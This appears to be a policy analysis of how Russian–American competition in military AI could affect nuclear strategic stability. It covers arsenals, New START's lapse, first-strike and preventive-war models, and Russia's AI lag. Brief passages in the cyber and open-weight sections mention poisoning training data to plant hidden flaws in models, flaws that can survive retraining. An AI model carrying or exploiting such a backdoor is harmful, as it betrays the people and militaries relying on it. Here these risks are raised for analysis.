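# Military AI Competition and Nuclear Stability between Russia and the United States

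## What is strategic stability, and what does it rest on between the United States and Russia?

Russia and the United States hold the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. Both are bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into their armed forces, and the United States leads in the underlying technology. The question is whether fear that the other's military AI will outclass its own makes either country more likely to strike first, launch on a false alarm, automate its nuclear command or build more weapons.

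### Deterrence by retaliation

Neither country can stop a large missile attack, so each relies on the threat of retaliation to deter one. The threat works only if, after the worst attack the enemy could launch, enough nuclear weapons would survive to inflict unacceptable damage and the order to fire them would still get through. Strategists call this a second-strike capability. Each country can only guess how much damage the other's leaders would find unacceptable, and neither has had to test its guess.

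Counterforce strikes, which target an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command rather than its cities, endanger its second-strike capability. A strike that destroyed most of the enemy's missiles before launch would reduce its retaliation. In a crisis, the stronger side may therefore be tempted to use its advantage, and the weaker side, knowing this, may want to fire before it loses its missiles. First-strike stability exists when neither side gains by attacking first. Arms-race stability exists when neither side feels it must build more or different weapons in peacetime to stay safe. Strategic stability covers both, but strengthening one can weaken the other. For example, a country that answers a counterforce threat with two hundred extra mobile missiles makes its retaliation more secure but also gives its rival a reason to build more weapons.

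The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a definition of strategic stability in 1990. The *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* (1990), issued by George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev at their Washington summit on 1 June, said future arms talks should seek measures that "remove incentives for a nuclear first strike", make forces more survivable and put offensive and defensive weapons into an appropriate relation. The two sides would put fewer warheads on each missile, give priority to weapons that are hard to destroy, and tell each other every January what changes they planned for the year. They also wanted to lower the chance of war through "accident, miscalculation, terrorism, or unexpected technological breakthrough". The statement gives no example of such a breakthrough, but military AI fits the phrase well enough.

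Putting more warheads on each missile raises concern because it makes the missile a more tempting target. Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at every silo, and each has an 80% chance of destroying it, independently of the other. The silo then has a 4% chance of surviving (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). If the missile inside carries one warhead, the attacker uses two warheads to destroy an average of 0.96, depleting its own arsenal faster than its victim's. If the missile carries ten, the same two warheads destroy an average of 9.6, even though the attacker's accuracy is the same.

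### One definition, two readings

Russian analysts still begin from the 1990 text. *Cyber Factors of Strategic Stability* (Karasev, 2020) treats it as the moment when both superpowers shared an understanding of the term, and holds that its core, the removal of first-strike incentives, remains relevant. Russia has since put much more weight on the clause about offence and defence. A missile shield too thin to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles a country has left after its enemy has struck first, so that country can see its enemy's shield as part of a first-strike capability. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited such shields for this reason, and as late as 1999 a US–Russian statement, reproduced in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1999), called the treaty "a cornerstone of strategic stability". The United States withdrew from it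 in 2002.

Russian officials have also added weapons in space and long-range conventional precision weapons to the list, the latter because they might destroy silos or command posts without anyone using nuclear weapons. In 2016 Russia and China issued a joint statement on "global strategic stability". Karasev reads it as changing the term's meaning from a military relation that follows from nuclear weapons to the whole state of international security.

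Washington has mostly kept to the narrower sense of strategic stability. Successive administrations have described missile defence as protection against small arsenals such as North Korea's. The last arms treaty with Russia did not limit current or planned US missile defences, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* notes, nor did it constrain long-range conventional strike. The Trump administration's plan for Golden Dome, a layered shield with a space-based part, makes the small-arsenals explanation harder to sustain. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* calls such a shield "fundamentally incompatible with the idea of accepted mutual vulnerability". American officials have different complaints. In February 2026 Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno called Russia's larger stock of tactical nuclear weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" for the United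 States, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*.

The disagreement affects which military uses of AI count as a strategic stability problem. On the narrow reading, military AI matters only where it changes whether nuclear forces would survive an attack or whether leaders would read a warning correctly. On the wide reading, an American lead in AI-guided conventional weapons is already a strategic problem, even if AI is never used in a nuclear system. An American official and a Russian one can therefore disagree about whether the same drone programme belongs in a discussion of strategic stability.

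### The two arsenals

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimates that the United States and Russia own about 83 per cent of the world's usable nuclear warheads. The table gives its figures for January 2026. "Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bomber bases, and the rest of the stockpile is in storage. Non-strategic (or tactical) weapons have shorter ranges, and no US–Russian treaty limiting strategic forces has covered them.

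| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) | 400 | 324 |
| Ballistic-missile submarines | 14 | 13 |
| Missiles those submarines can carry | 280 | 208 |
| Nuclear-capable bombers | 65 | 60 |
| Warheads deployed on ICBMs | 400 | about 892 |
| Warheads deployed on submarines | about 970 | about 704 |
| Warheads at strategic bomber bases | about 300 | about 200 |
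| Non-strategic warheads | 200 | 1,794 |
| Military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 |

The United States and Russia have similar numbers of deployed strategic warheads but distribute them differently. The United States keeps almost three-fifths of its warheads on submarines and a quarter on land. Its 400 Minuteman III missiles, each with one warhead, are in silos in the upper Midwest and the Rocky Mountain states. Russia keeps half of its deployed strategic warheads on land. About 126 of its ICBMs are in silos, and about 198 are on heavy trucks that can leave their garrisons and hide.

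Russia has preferred land-based missiles for several long-standing reasons. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones for most of the Cold War, and their routes to the open ocean ran through waters that NATO navies watched. Russia also has an enormous interior where it can disperse missiles. Missiles on land are easier for a central authority to control and send orders to than submerged submarines. The Strategic Rocket Forces, a separate branch of the military since 1959, have also had a strong incentive to defend their share of the budget.

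That preference makes Russia more dependent on warning. An enemy knows the position of every silo years in advance. Truck-mounted launchers are hard to hit once they have dispersed, but on an ordinary day many of them are in known garrisons, and a submarine at its pier is an easy target. Russia could therefore retaliate much more strongly after a few days of rising tension than on an ordinary day, which is why a surprise attack worries Russian planners more than it needs to worry American ones.

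Attacking each Russian silo with two warheads would take 252 American warheads and threaten the roughly 334 warheads on the missiles inside. Forty of those missiles are SS-18s, Soviet-era heavy missiles that can carry ten warheads each but probably carry five. If Russia loaded them fully, the same attack would threaten about 534 warheads. A Russian attack on American silos makes less sense, because firing two warheads at each of the 400 silos would use 800, half of all the warheads on Russia's missiles, to destroy at most 400.

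None of this means that the United States could disarm Russia. Russia's submarines carry 704 warheads across about eleven boats, or about 64 per boat. Each warhead has a yield of around 100 kilotons, several times that of the Hiroshima bomb. One boat that escaped could destroy dozens of cities, and a dispersed regiment of mobile missiles could destroy more. To disarm Russia, the United States would have to find nearly all of these weapons at nearly the same moment. For most of the nuclear age no sensor has come close to making that possible, and Russia's confidence that it could retaliate depends on this remaining true.

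### Warning, and launching on it

A country can also protect its silo-based nuclear missiles by launching them when sensors report an incoming attack, before the enemy's warheads land. This is called launch on warning. Karasev writes that Russia has adopted this posture, while the United States keeps it as an option. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on ballistic missiles worldwide are on high operational alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

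Infrared satellites detect the heat of rocket engines soon after launch, and ground radars pick up the missiles or their warheads later in the flight. Both countries require two independent methods of detection to agree before they treat an attack as real, a rule called dual phenomenology. Officers then assess the size and direction of the attack, contact the president and pass on any order through the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) network. NC3 consists of the people, sensors and links that a state uses to warn, command and restrain its nuclear forces. An ICBM takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries, and a missile from a submarine close to the coast may take less than half that time. After detection and confirmation, the leader may have only minutes to decide.

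Launch on warning makes a counterforce attack on silos less attractive, because the silos may be empty when the warheads arrive, but it also raises the risk that a false alarm starts a war. A country with half of its deployed strategic warheads on land benefits more from this posture than one with most of them at sea, but it also depends more on accurate warning.

### What New START limited, and what lapsed

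From 2011, New START was the one treaty limiting these forces. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in 2010, and it capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers, deployed and non-deployed combined. It counted each bomber as one warhead no matter how many the aircraft could carry, which is why independent estimates are higher than the official counts. For March 2023, the United States declared 1,419 warheads on 662 missiles and bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

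Russia was closer to the cap. Kristensen and Korda estimated that Russian missiles alone carried about 1,596 warheads, slightly above the cap, but their figures are too rough to show a breach. The State Department, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, found that Russia may have exceeded the cap "by a small number during portions of 2024" but saw no large-scale activity above the limits.

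Verification was as important as the limits themselves. New START allowed eighteen on-site inspections a year. The two sides exchanged lists of how many warheads each missile carried, and, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains, inspectors could then pick one missile at short notice and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them. Any inspection could therefore expose cheating. NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* lists the other means of verification: satellites, regular data exchanges, notifications, and the sharing of flight-test data from up to five launches a year.

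Most of this had stopped well before the treaty ended. Russia has not facilitated inspections since 2022, according to the State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025), and it also stopped sending data and notifications after Vladimir Putin announced a "suspension" in February 2023. The United States responded in kind. The treaty's expiry on 5 February 2026 removed the legal ceiling and any obligation to resume inspections. Putin had offered to keep to the central limits informally for a year, but Liang reports that the United States had not replied by the time the treaty expired. A week later, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would respect the limits for as long as the United States did. That arrangement has no verification, and Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) found that the two countries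 were holding no dialogue on arms control six months later.

The Federation of American Scientists calculates that, without the ceilings, the United States and Russia could each nearly double their deployed arsenals by loading their existing missiles and bombers to the maximum. Its analysts think so large an increase is highly unlikely. They worry more about the loss of information, because planners who cannot count the other side's warheads tend to assume the worst. As a result, the analysts expect both countries to spend more on missile defence, cyber capabilities and AI.

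### Four military uses of AI

Military AI here means machine learning and related systems used by armed forces. It affects different parts of the nuclear balance depending on how it is used. In each use, what the systems can do now may differ from what they might do later, and governments act on their beliefs about these capabilities, which may differ from both.

In intelligence analysis, AI sorts more satellite images, radar returns, intercepted signals and sonar recordings than human analysts could go through. This affects survivability, since a mobile launcher or a submarine is safe only while nobody can find it. Karasev mentions the theory that swimming drones might one day track missile submarines, and notes that losing this concealment would create an incentive to strike first. He also says that a country that launches on warning is less likely to launch by mistake if the same tools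 help it read its sensors better.

Decision-support software assesses a situation, predicts what an enemy will do or proposes a response to a commander. It could ease the time pressure of launch on warning, but it could also speed up a process whose slowness is a safeguard. Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer, whom Karasev quotes, argued in 2017 that where strategic stability is under threat "some remainder of human slowness is a good thing". Kristensen and Korda write that machine learning already contributes to many NC3 systems, presumably mainly for maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring rather than launch authority, targeting or advice in a crisis. Its main role is uncertain because every nuclear-armed state keeps so much about these systems secret.

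Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets with varying amounts of human involvement. The US Defense Department distinguishes weapons that select and engage targets with no further human action once activated, weapons that do so while an operator can step in and stop them, and weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected. These weapons can threaten nuclear forces without carrying nuclear warheads. A cheap conventional drone that can find a bomber on its airfield or a missile launcher on a forest road is a counterforce weapon, even if it wasn't designed as one.

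AI can help with cyber operations, both in attacking computer networks and in defending them, but it also has weaknesses of its own. An enemy who corrupts a system's training data can plant a hidden flaw in it, and experiments with image recognition have shown that tiny changes to a picture can produce a badly wrong answer. Nuclear command networks were long protected in part by their age and isolation, because modern hacking tools are of little use against custom-built hardware with no internet connection. Karasev thought in 2020 that this protection was rapidly disappearing. The Russian Defence Ministry had announced that its missile forces would finish switching to digital transmission that year, and the United States was also replacing its old systems.

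## How can fear of falling behind lead to war or to an arms race?

Most of the theory about falling behind a rival is decades older than military AI. It covers arms races between countries that only want to be safe, as well as pre-emptive and preventive attacks. A government attacks pre-emptively because an enemy attack seems imminent, and preventively because it expects the balance of power to be worse later. A lagging power, meaning a state that is behind or believes it is, can feel all of these pressures at once, though they have different triggers.

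### Arming for safety

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the classic account of how two cautious countries end up in an arms race. In a security dilemma, the steps a state takes to protect itself often make other states less safe, whatever it intends. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize Germany's colonies and stop its trade. When Germany built a fleet of its own, Foreign Secretary Edward Grey warned the king that German naval superiority would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that the German fleet threatened Britain, but thought the British often overlooked the threat their own navy posed to Germany.

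The severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether countries can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Jervis divided the balance between attack and defence into two questions. The first is whether a dollar spent on defence offsets more than a dollar spent on offence. If it does, each country can answer a build-up with a smaller one, and the arms race dies out. For example, an increase of 100 missiles might draw a reply of 60, then 36, then 22. If each reply must instead be larger than the last build-up, the same increase might draw 120 and then 144, and the race continues. The second question is whether it is better to shoot first or wait in a crisis, when both countries have only the weapons they already have.

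With nuclear weapons, the usual meanings of "offensive" and "defensive" are reversed. Neither the United States nor Russia can protect its cities, so a missile useful only against cities counts as defensive, because nobody would fire it except in retaliation. Missile shields and systems for hunting submarines count as offensive because they could weaken the other side's ability to retaliate, which was the concern behind the ABM Treaty. Jervis favored missile submarines because they do not hunt each other, so neither side has to match the other's fleet. A country content with the status quo could decline to build the anti-submarine forces that would threaten them. But he also recognized that a navy has to study submarine hunting to find out whether its own submarines are safe. AI that sorts sonar recordings raises the same problem, because the better a navy tests its own submarines' concealment,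 the more it learns about finding its rival's.

### Striking first because the other side might

In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960), then a strategist at the RAND Corporation, worked out how sure a government must be of an enemy attack for a first strike to look sensible. He called this level of certainty the "critical risk". In a simplified version, the government loses nothing if there is peace, F if it starts a war, and S if the enemy starts one. If its leaders put the probability of an enemy attack at q, striking means a certain loss of F and waiting means an average loss of qS, so striking looks better once q exceeds F/S.

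Suppose S is 100. If F is 90, because the enemy could still retaliate almost as hard as it could attack, leaders need to be more than 90% sure that an attack is coming to justify striking first. If F falls to 50, because a first strike would now destroy much of the enemy's force, they need to be only more than 50% sure. Ellsberg worried that a low enough threshold could make a strike look rational even on the ambiguous signals that every warning system occasionally produces.

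A lagging power's own weapons have not improved, so its F probably has not fallen. Its rival's AI would change S and q. If better tracking let the rival destroy more of the lagging power's missiles on the ground, the lagging power would have less left to fight or bargain with, and S would rise. With F at 90 and S at 150, the threshold drops to 0.6. The rival would also have more to gain from going first, which gives the lagging power a reason to raise its estimate of q. This effect is limited for the United States and Russia because F and S both already include the loss of most large cities, which leaves S little room to rise. As long as that holds, the threshold stays close to 1.

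Ellsberg's example was a proposal to put American missiles on exposed, fixed sites in Europe. The missiles would have done little to weaken a well-planned Soviet attack, because the Soviet Union could have destroyed them without warning, but they would have made an American first strike much more damaging. So a deployment that its backers meant as a deterrent would have lowered the Soviet threshold for attacking. Ellsberg preferred submarines, bombers on airborne alert, and hardened or mobile missiles, which raise the threshold because they can survive an attack.

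Each side's fear of attack can also raise the other's estimate of q. The economist Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether a small chance of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side responds to the other's fear. Suppose, as an invented example, that each government starts by putting the chance of an attack at 10%, and each percentage point in one side's estimate adds half a point to the other's. The estimates settle at 20% (10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on). If each point adds 0.8 of a point instead, they settle at 50%, which equals the lower threshold above but is well below 90%. Ellsberg thought this interaction mattered most when both countries' thresholds were low.

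In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, a 1995 article that much of the later work builds on, Fearon notes that the political scientist Robert Powell had argued that rational adversaries would not fall into this spiral. Fearon thinks that if each side would attack only because it expected the other to, they should be able to resolve the problem by talking. He finds it harder to dismiss the case of two gunslingers who would each gladly shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than face a fair fight. Talking does not help them, because neither can convincingly promise to leave the other alone.

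Fearon gives the condition under which a first-strike advantage rules out any peaceful settlement. Suppose a state would win with probability 0.7 if it attacked first and 0.4 if it waited for the enemy to attack. No settlement can hold if the two sides' combined costs of war are less than the difference, 0.3, times the value of what they are fighting over. The costs of a nuclear war are far higher than that. Fearon doubts that any real war began in quite this way. He points out that European leaders did not reason like this even in July 1914, when they held extreme views about the value of striking first. He thinks a first-strike advantage makes other causes of war more dangerous by shrinking the range of deals that both sides would keep.

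### Fighting now because later will be worse

A declining state may choose war even when it expects no attack. In Fearon's model, this happens because the rising state cannot commit itself to future terms. It may sincerely offer generous terms today, but both sides know it will demand more once it is stronger. The declining state therefore fights to avoid the worse peace terms it would have to accept later.

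In a simplified numerical example, the declining state would win a war now with probability 0.5 and later with probability 0.1. War does it damage equal to 0.1 of the stake, and the damage lasts, so it counts in the future as well as the present. The present has a weight of 1, and W is the weight of the whole future relative to the present.

- If it fights now, it can expect half the stake minus the cost, or 0.4, in the present and again in the future. The total is 0.4(1 + W).
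- If it waits, the best its rival can offer is the whole stake for the present, worth 1. Later, a war would gain it 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, so the rival can take everything and no promise to do otherwise is believable. Peace is worth at most 1.

War is the better choice only if 0.4(1 + W) is greater than 1, so W has to exceed 1.5. Almost any government would meet this condition if the rival's advantage will arrive within a year, because it cares more than 1.5 times as much about everything after that year as about the year itself.

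If the cost of war rises to 0.6, fighting yields 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 in the present and the same in the future. No value of W makes that worthwhile, because a state that stays at peace can at worst lose the stake and get zero. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) reaches a similar result with a slightly different model, in which war destroys a fraction d of everything at stake. When the future weighs heavily, the declining state in that model fights if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than d/(1 − d). If war destroys a tenth of the stake, a fall of just over 0.11 is enough. If war destroys half, the chance of winning would have to fall by more than 1, which is impossible. A full nuclear exchange would destroy more than half of anything the Russian or American government cares about.

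This conclusion assumes that losing the peace is worth at least zero. Leaders who expected a dominant rival to destroy their state, or to kill them, might value it lower. If waiting were worth −0.2 in the future, twice as bad as the −0.1 of a war, peace would yield at most 1 − 0.2W and war would yield −0.1(1 + W), so war would be the better choice once W passed 11. Nuclear weapons could therefore fail to deter preventive war in this model, but only if leaders were patient and thought life under the other side's superiority would be worse than a nuclear war. An ordinary lead in military AI does not seem that bad, although some people think a decisive one might be.

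The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. Powell shows that large, rapid shifts drive preventive war, and that a first-strike advantage works in much the same way, since a state that waits gives the advantage to its enemy. Under his condition, if war destroys a tenth of the stake, a fall in the declining state's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.1 would cause a war if it happened in one step, but not if it happened in eight steps of 0.05, because the rising state could make enough concessions at each step to prevent an attack. Fearon adds that a rising state sometimes has reason to limit its own new strength, or to pass some of it on, to avoid being attacked. European great powers did this when they let each other take compensating territory.

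Powell also identifies cost as a separate motive for war. A state may prefer to fight if deterring its rival forever would be more expensive than eliminating the threat. Russia has a much smaller economy than the United States, so an endless technological race would strain it more. But a nuclear war would harm Russia more than any level of defence spending, so this motive is more likely to push Moscow towards cheap countermeasures than towards an attack.

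### What a lagging power can do short of war

War is the last item on a long list of options. The table gives the likely effect of the others.

| Option | First-strike stability | Arms-race stability |
|---|---|---|
| Build more weapons | Helps if they can survive an attack, harms if they are exposed or suited to counterforce | Harms |
| Disperse forces | Helps, though a sudden dispersal in a crisis can look like preparation for war | Little effect, or helps if it replaces building |
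| Launch sooner | Makes silos a poorer target, but a false alarm is more likely to start a war | Little direct effect |
| Delegate launch authority to officers or machines | Makes retaliation more certain, but also makes a mistaken or unauthorised launch more likely | Little direct effect |
| Sabotage the rival's systems | Harms, above all if the victim takes it for the start of an attack | May slow the leader, but invites replies in kind |
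| Copy the technology | Helps if it improves warning, harms if it improves targeting | Usually harms, though a narrower gap may calm the side that is behind |
| Find allies | Helps if they share warning data, harms if they add new routes into a war | Harms if the rival starts arming against both |
| Negotiate | Helps if each side can check what the other does | Helps |

Schelling (1980) pointed out in *The strategy of conflict* that worrying about surprise attack can reverse the usual view that fewer weapons are safer. Suppose a country wants 100 missiles left after an attack, and each attacking warhead has an even chance of destroying one. If it owns 200 missiles, the enemy can cut them to 100 by firing 200 warheads. If it owns 400, the enemy needs 800 warheads, two for each missile, to leave 100. The larger force gives the enemy less reason to strike in a crisis, but also a reason to build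 800 warheads.

A country that fears losing its missiles on the ground can disperse them or plan to launch them sooner, but only dispersal gives its leaders more time. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling argued that a force able to survive an attack is the best protection against accidental and false-alarm war, because a government that can retaliate tomorrow does not have to decide in the next few minutes. But new submarines and mobile launchers take years to build and cost a great deal, while a government can change its launch rules in a week for almost nothing. A lagging power that is short of money will therefore find the most dangerous options the easiest to afford.

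Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, connects this temptation to AI. If AI speeds up conventional war, leaders may fear losing too quickly to make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. That fear would make launch on warning and advance delegation of launch authority more attractive. He expects the states least confident in their second-strike capability to take the greatest risks with AI in their nuclear systems. A wargame described by Krause, Peh and Warren in *Strategic Stability and Emerging Russian and Chinese Technologies* gives this expectation a little experimental support. Teams whose nuclear command networks had cyber weaknesses turned to automation and "dead hand" orders, which direct forces to retaliate even if the leadership is gone. They accepted less safety and control to send a stronger deterrent signal. However, they were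 responding to a cyber weakness, not a gap in AI, and wargame players don't face the real consequences of their decisions.

*Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (Schelling, 2005; first published in 1960) treats measures against surprise attack as part of military policy, in which a country works with its enemy to improve its own position. On this view, negotiation is not an admission of weakness by the side that is behind, although it can look like one. By the same reasoning, Russia could want limits on American counterforce for the same reason it wants more mobile missiles.

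### What AI changes

Other countries cannot easily see how good a military AI system is. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show that two drones that look identical may run software a generation apart. The side that is ahead cannot easily prove it either, because a convincing demonstration would help its rival find countermeasures. Fearon describes a similar problem before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances of winning at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much a decade of reforms had improved their army. They could not use this knowledge in bargaining, because the Russians would have dismissed a boast, and a full explanation would have revealed the war plan. Russia refused to compromise, and the two countries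 went to war.

In that case Russia underestimated its opponent, but governments seem at least as likely to overestimate AI. Krause and colleagues expect governments to assume the worst about technologies whose effects nobody has seen yet. Horowitz observes that new technologies often go through a "hype period", when people believe they work better than they do. Russia could therefore arm against an American capability that does not exist, and the United States could overrate its own capabilities and act more boldly as a result. Uncertainty can also restrain governments. Fearon notes that if a technology makes both total victory and total defeat more likely, a state that cares mainly about survival may become less willing to fight.

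Because military AI is largely software, it blurs the distinction between offence and defence that Jervis relied on. A program that detects missile launches in satellite data can, with different training, find launchers hidden in a forest. Software is also easy to copy. A state that steals a trained model may narrow a gap that took years to open, although it would still need satellites, drones and trained crews. A government that promised to delete a targeting program could secretly keep a copy, which makes the rising state's promises even less believable than in Fearon's model. A state could easily hand over software as compensation, for example by giving a nervous rival better early-warning tools, but the rival would have to trust that the code contained no hidden flaw.

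AI can also improve quickly, and Powell identifies rapid shifts as the dangerous kind. Within weeks, a new model might improve an intelligence agency's analysis of every image it collects. The nuclear balance would change more slowly, because the agency would still need enough sensors to collect the images, and the country's armed forces would need missiles or aircraft that could reach the targets in time. This hardware takes years to build, and the other side can learn of much of it in advance. A sudden improvement in software is therefore most dangerous when a country already has the hardware.

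### Do states really attack nuclear powers to stop them getting stronger?

No government has started a full-scale war to prevent a nuclear-armed rival from growing stronger, though several have had the chance. Some American officers argued for attacking the Soviet Union while its arsenal was still small, but their presidents refused. In 1969, Soviet officials asked foreign diplomats how their governments would react to a strike on China's young nuclear programme, but Moscow held back. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

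Historians disagree about how common preventive war was before nuclear weapons. Fearon quotes A.J.P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. He also cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who found that preventive motives are rarely enough by themselves to cause war. The Prussian statesman Otto von Bismarck called preventive war "suicide from fear of death", which is close to literally true for a nuclear power.

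The lack of preventive wars is a strong objection to the idea that Russia would deliberately start a nuclear war because it was losing an AI race, and the preventive model's calculations support that objection. But the record is less reassuring than it looks, because there are only a few cases, and in hardly any of them did a nuclear power believe it was about to lose its ability to retaliate. The record also provides little evidence about pre-emption, since a leader who misreads a warning thinks the war has already begun.

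In 1914, German leaders feared that Russian military power would keep growing. Fearon does not think this fear caused the war by itself, but it made them much more willing to risk one when a crisis arose over Serbia. A Russian government that feared American AI could behave similarly, without deciding on a preventive attack. It might prepare its missiles to launch on shorter notice, or take a risk in a conventional war that it would have refused if it had been surer that it could retaliate.

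## How far behind the United States is Russia in military AI?

Russia is years behind the United States in the chips that train the most capable AI models, and well behind in the models themselves, but it may not be behind at all in small battlefield drones. These comparisons matter differently for nuclear stability because software that sorts satellite images of a whole continent could one day help find missile launchers, while a small drone with a range of 40 kilometres cannot reach a missile silo in Montana from Russia.

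### Chips and computing power

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised processors running for weeks or months. Russia cannot make them, and since 2022 export controls have kept its companies from legally buying the best ones, designed by the American firm Nvidia. Smuggling made up for part of the shortfall for a while, but grey-market imports fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026, according to Novaya Gazeta, cited in bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race*. Nvidia can now use network delays to tell which country a chip is running in, and can block chips in Russia. Chinese manufacturers could in principle supply substitutes, but they serve Chinese customers first, and Russian buyers may wait years.

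Russian-made replacements are years away. Baikal's AI accelerators should appear around 2029 or 2030, and they already lag behind Nvidia's current products. The Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* notes that Russia hopes to master 28-nanometre chip production by 2030. That technology dates from 2011, and the leading AI chips now use 3-nanometre processes.

*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the Russian government plans to raise the country's domestic computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop by 2030. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. If Russia counts calculations at the 16-bit precision common in AI training, 1 exaflop is about a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. If it counts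 at the 64-bit precision used to rank supercomputers, it is about 15,000. The American company xAI opened a single data centre in 2024 with 100,000 H100s. The Russian figure may leave out some privately owned machines, but the gap would still be large unless it leaves out a great many.

Small chips are easier to get. Ukrainian military intelligence keeps a public database of electronics from captured and crashed Russian weapons, and Bondar found 705 parts in it that came from drones and could support AI. American firms had made about 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory, while Chinese firms had made less than 9% of the total. But most of Russia's imports of advanced chips are shipped from China. The Wall Street Journal's analysis of trade data, which track where parts were shipped from rather than who made them, found that China and Hong Kong supplied 92% of Russia's imported graphics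 processors and other advanced parts in 2024, up from 22% in 2021. Russia therefore depends on American designs and on Chinese middlemen to deliver them. Indian firms have also shipped parts to Russia, including servers containing $300 million worth of Nvidia chips.

This dependence has not been crippling for drones. A drone needs only one small processor, and the kind Ukraine keeps finding in Russian drones is a commercial product that robot makers buy all over the world. Data centres need thousands of large processors, which are much harder to smuggle and keep running.

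### Models, people and money

Russia's main language models are GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sber, and YandexGPT. They do badly even in Russian. The Wall Street Journal (2025) reported that in December 2025 the best Russian model ranked 25th on the Russian-language version of LM Arena, a site where users rate the answers of competing models. Older versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini ranked higher. *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (Kiselev, 2026) describes GigaChat as a niche product sold mainly to the Russian state.

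Estimates of Russia's lag vary widely. *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (bne IntelliNews, 2025) reports that Russian industry leaders told Kommersant in September 2025 that they were about six months behind, while the Jamestown Foundation puts the lag at three to five years. The six-month figure comes from people with models to sell and is hard to reconcile with 25th place. Both estimates could still be partly right, because a company can copy a new training method within months but not a chip factory.

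The shortage of people will take longer to fix than the shortage of servers. Many Russian specialists emigrated after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russian universities produced 3,048 AI graduates that year, and the government wants 15,500 a year by 2030, but more graduates will not help much if they leave. Kiselev points to Nebius, a company that Yandex's founder set up in the Netherlands. In 2025 it signed a multi-billion-dollar deal to supply Microsoft with computing power. He thinks no firm based in Russia could have won that contract, partly because of sanctions and partly because no global company wants Russian state agencies reading its clients' data.

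Russia spent about 0.94% of its GDP on research and development in 2023, compared with 2.6% in China, according to the Atlantic Council. The Russian government wants companies' annual investment in AI to rise from 123 billion roubles (about $1.5 billion) to 850 billion (about $11 billion) by 2030. The Pentagon's budget request for the 2027 fiscal year includes $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, according to MeriTalk, more than five times the Russian target for private investment. Engineering costs less in Russia, and Congress may approve less than the Pentagon requested, but neither is nearly enough to account for a gap of that size.

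### Catching up with other people's models

Russia's national AI strategy names the United States and China as the leaders and does not set out to match them. Bondar finds that Russian developers instead build on open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public. Anyone can download these models, run them on their own machines and train them further on their own data. Russian developers use Meta's Llama from the United States, Mistral's models from France, and Qwen and DeepSeek from China.

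Downloading an existing model lets Russia skip training, the most expensive step. The original developer has already paid for the months of computation that training required, and adapting the model to Russian military documents or drone footage takes a small fraction of that computation. Sanctions cannot remove a model that Russia has already downloaded. The model also runs without an internet connection, which suits a military network.

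Open-weight models cannot put Russia ahead, though, because its rivals can download them on the same day, and the best American models are not open. Meta or Alibaba could also stop releasing theirs. A large model needs powerful chips every time somebody uses it, so a country short of servers would still struggle to run one for thousands of intelligence analysts. Russia would also need data to feed into the model, and the United States has far more satellites to collect it.

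Building on foreign AI is also politically difficult for Russia, because in November 2025 Vladimir Putin insisted that defence and the security services must rely only on AI developed by Russians. The Journal reports that some leading Russian models are based on Chinese ones, so a model that Moscow calls sovereign may be a Chinese one with additional Russian training. Any flaw planted in the original could survive that training.

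### What the Pentagon is buying

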